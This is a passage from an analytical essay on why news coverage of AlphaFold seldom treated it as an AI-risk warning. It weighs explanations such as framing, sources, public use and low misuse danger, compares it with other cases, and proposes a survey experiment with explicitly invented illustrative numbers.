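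Early coverage of AlphaFold falls between the top two rows. Reporters quoted both DeepMind and outside biologists, some of whom had ties to the contest.

The articles most critical of AI were those that quoted politicians, former employees or activists. Costs dominated in 63 per cent of the articles that quoted politicians or government officials, in 56 per cent of those that quoted former employees of a company, and in seven of the eight that quoted activists. Among the former employees, Vicsek and colleagues mention Timnit Gebru, whose dispute with Google began in the same week as AlphaFold's triumph. Nobody had resigned over AlphaFold, no minister had proposed to regulate it, and no campaign group opposed it. Magalhães and Smit describe AI news as a drama in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for power, but in 2020 the only dispute about AlphaFold was among scientists,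 over the use of a word.

It is less clear that it mattered whether science or technology reporters wrote the stories. Cade Metz, who wrote The New York Times story about the contest, was probably the most prolific AI reporter in the English-speaking press. Ryazanov and colleagues mention an earlier study of 3,098 AI articles from four outlets, of which he had written more than 200. His newspaper was also often sceptical. Of its articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 38 per cent were still mostly about drawbacks, compared with 7 per cent at The Wall Street Journal. In those articles, the reporters supplied the criticism themselves. Metz did the same with AlphaFold, but his doubts were about how much it would help drug discovery.

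The toxic-molecule study counts against any simple version of this explanation. The company's researchers, who were heavily invested, wrote the paper that alarmed people after a conference asked them about misuse. Hassabis also discussed misuse when TIME's journalist asked about it. Whether someone has asked about misuse may matter more than who tells the story.

### No public users

Most people first encountered a powerful AI system by typing to it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that by February 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them daily. A person who has watched a machine write a passable essay can imagine it taking a job or deceiving someone. AlphaFold's predictions were also free to look up, but people who don't study proteins have no reason to visit the database, and the coloured ribbons it displays mean little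 without training.

The timing seems to support this, because concern jumped in the months after millions of people tried ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was also general, commercially important and constantly in the news, so its launch introduced several possible causes at once. Ryazanov and colleagues say they cannot establish that the launch caused the change in reporting.

Later figures suggest that use alone does not make people worried. The number of Americans using chatbots grew substantially between the summer of 2024 and early 2026, while the overall share who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed at about half. It rose steeply only among adults under 30, from 39 to 55 per cent. Brauner and colleagues cite a pooled analysis which found that familiarity lowers the risk people see in narrow AI systems. If that applies to AlphaFold, giving the public a way to use it might have made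 it look even safer.

A system can also be received as a warning without public use. Nobody outside the company had tried the software that listed toxic molecules, but people could understand its output without seeing the program because the list included nerve agents. AlphaFold's median score of 92.4, by contrast, takes several paragraphs to explain.

### No victim and little danger

Perhaps reporters did not write about danger because there was hardly any. AlphaFold had injured nobody, and the experts DeepMind consulted thought it would not make harm meaningfully easier. Reporters tend to write about AI risk when someone has been harmed or when it is easy to imagine someone being harmed. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 90 per cent of the articles were mainly about the present, and the usual complaints were about systems that already worked badly or treated people unfairly. Allaham and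 colleagues found the same preference for present harms on a larger scale.

However, the reporters who wrote about the contest in 2020 could not have relied on the experts' judgement, because DeepMind had not yet published it. The low danger could have kept them quiet only indirectly, if the biologists they interviewed had no worries to pass on. That is possible, but those biologists were not weapons specialists and might have had nothing to say about a real danger either.

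The toxic-molecule study drew a lot of attention, although it had no victims and some experienced drug designers thought its danger was only theoretical. So a danger that experts consider low can still draw attention. The study described a harm that people could picture, because it involved a known weapon. To picture harm from AlphaFold, a reader would have had to imagine somebody using a predicted structure to alter a protein, making that protein in a laboratory and finding a way to spread it.

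Low misuse risk is the only one of the six explanations that would make the silence reasonable. Benefit framing, friendly sources and competing news could all have hidden a real danger. If experts were right that AlphaFold added little risk of misuse, the press missed little by ignoring it. That would not excuse ignoring the speed of AI progress, which DeepMind's review did not assess and which does not depend on whether AlphaFold itself could hurt anyone.

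### Competing news

The contest result was announced during the pandemic, two days before Britain approved the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine. AI was also getting less news coverage. In the newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues searched, articles about AI increased steadily from about 2016, peaked in 2019 and then declined, before surging in 2023. Almost all of AlphaFold's first two years came between that peak and the surge.

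Competing news is unlikely to be the main reason that coverage of AlphaFold left out misuse. It would probably have reduced coverage of AlphaFold in general, but the contest result was major news in the science press and in national newspapers, and a sentence on misuse would have taken little space. Reporters also covered the toxic-molecule study, which appeared in March 2022, within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

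The pandemic probably changed what the news meant more than how much of it there was. It gave reporters a reason to ask about disease, and in another year they might have asked different questions. The pandemic is therefore part of the explanation based on AlphaFold's benefits, not a rival to it.

Limited attention may better explain why specialists did not treat AlphaFold as a warning. In December 2020, people who worried about AI also had GPT-3 and Gebru's dispute with Google to discuss.

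### The cases compared

The table compares five of the explanations with seven cases. It omits competing news because no one has measured that for each case. The entries for ChatGPT summarise thousands of stories, so they are rougher than the others.

| Case | Main angle | Narrow system? | Main voices | Could the public try it? | Danger of the system itself | Heard as a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
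| AlphaFold result, 2020 | Medicine | Yes | DeepMind, biologists | No | Nobody had published a judgement | Hardly |
| AlphaFold database, 2021–2022 | Medicine, generosity | Yes | DeepMind, EMBL-EBI | Yes, with little reason to | Low, said DeepMind's experts | Rarely; TIME asked |
| Toxic molecules, 2022 | Weapons | Yes | Its makers, a security scholar | No | Disputed; no victim | Yes |
| ChatGPT, 2022–2023 | Mixed | No | Companies, experts, politicians | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
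| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Medicine | Yes | DeepMind, biologists | Yes, with limits | Low, said DeepMind's experts | Partly |
| Physics Nobel, 2024 | Achievement and danger | Early networks were; later ones not | The laureates | Yes, as chatbots | Disputed, for later systems | Yes |
| Chemistry Nobel, 2024 | Achievement, medicine | Yes | The laureates | As for AlphaFold | Low for AlphaFold | Rarely, and about AI in general |

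The main angle matches the last column best, but the match is partly circular, because the evidence that people heard the toxic-molecule study as a warning comes largely from newspaper articles that presented it as one. To show that the angle caused the reaction, a researcher would have to measure what readers thought separately from what the articles said.

Each of the other explanations fails on at least one row of the table. The toxic-molecule study was a warning even though it was narrow and had no public users and no victim. The voices explanation does not fit that study either, if it means that people with a stake always tell a positive story. Combinations of explanations fit better. In every case that people clearly heard as a warning, somebody with authority had linked the danger to that system or its descendants. Nobody did this for AlphaFold in 2020, but Fortune's story on AlphaFold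 3 had a section on bioweapons, and DeepMind published its own paper on the subject the same day.

With seven cases and five features, many combinations of features would fit equally well. A sceptic could also say that there was no authoritative warning because there was no danger, in which case the lack of a warning explains nothing on its own. More cases of the same kind would not help much, because cheerful stories and narrow scientific systems tend to occur together.

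### An experiment that could separate framing from domain

Researchers could separate the effect of the kind of AI system from the effect of how the news is framed by writing four versions of a short, invented news article. All four would report the same result, an AI system that predicts protein shapes with laboratory accuracy years before experts expected it. In two versions the system would be narrow, like AlphaFold. In the other two it would be a general assistant that can also write, plan and use a computer. For each kind of system, one article would lead with medicine and the other with the experts' failed forecasts and the possibility of misuse. Each participant would read one version, chosen at random.

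Both articles would have to contain the same true facts, differing only in order and emphasis. Otherwise the article about misuse could worry readers more simply by telling them more about risk. Participants would first write down whatever the article made them think of, before any question mentioned danger. They would then rate the danger of this system and of AI in general, each from 0 to 100, and estimate when AI will match human experts at most work. The three questions need to be separate because a reader could correctly think that a protein program is safe and still expect powerful AI sooner.

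Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average ratings for the danger of AI in general came out like this:

| | Medicine first | Forecasts and misuse first |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow system | 30 | 45 |
| General system | 50 | 65 |

The effect of the telling is the average difference between the columns, and the effect of the kind of system is the average difference between the rows:

Telling = [(45 − 30) + (65 − 50)] / 2 = 15

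System = [(50 − 30) + (65 − 45)] / 2 = 20

On these figures both explanations would be right, and the kind of system would matter slightly more. If the columns hardly differed, the medical story would have done little to lower readers' estimates of danger, which would count against the benefit explanation. The two effects might also depend on each other. If the top row had ratings of 30 and 31 while the bottom row stayed at 50 and 65, readers would be ignoring warnings about narrow systems, and DeepMind could have presented AlphaFold in almost any way without alarming the public.

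An experiment with about 200 readers for each version, or 800 in all, would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists call small. Detecting whether one effect depends on the other, if that dependence is equally small, would take about 3,200 people, slightly fewer than the 3,488 in Pew's 2026 survey. The researchers should also add a plain version of each article with neither medicine nor misuse in the lead. Without it, they could not tell whether the medical version made people calmer, which is the claim about AlphaFold, or the misuse version made them anxious.

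Such an experiment would measure readers, but much of the silence came from reporters. In a second experiment, researchers could give working journalists one of two press releases, identical except that one includes a paragraph on how the company assessed misuse. They would count how many of the resulting articles mention misuse, and how many journalists ask about it when the release does not mention it. If hardly any ask, then what the company puts in the release largely determines whether the public hears about the danger.
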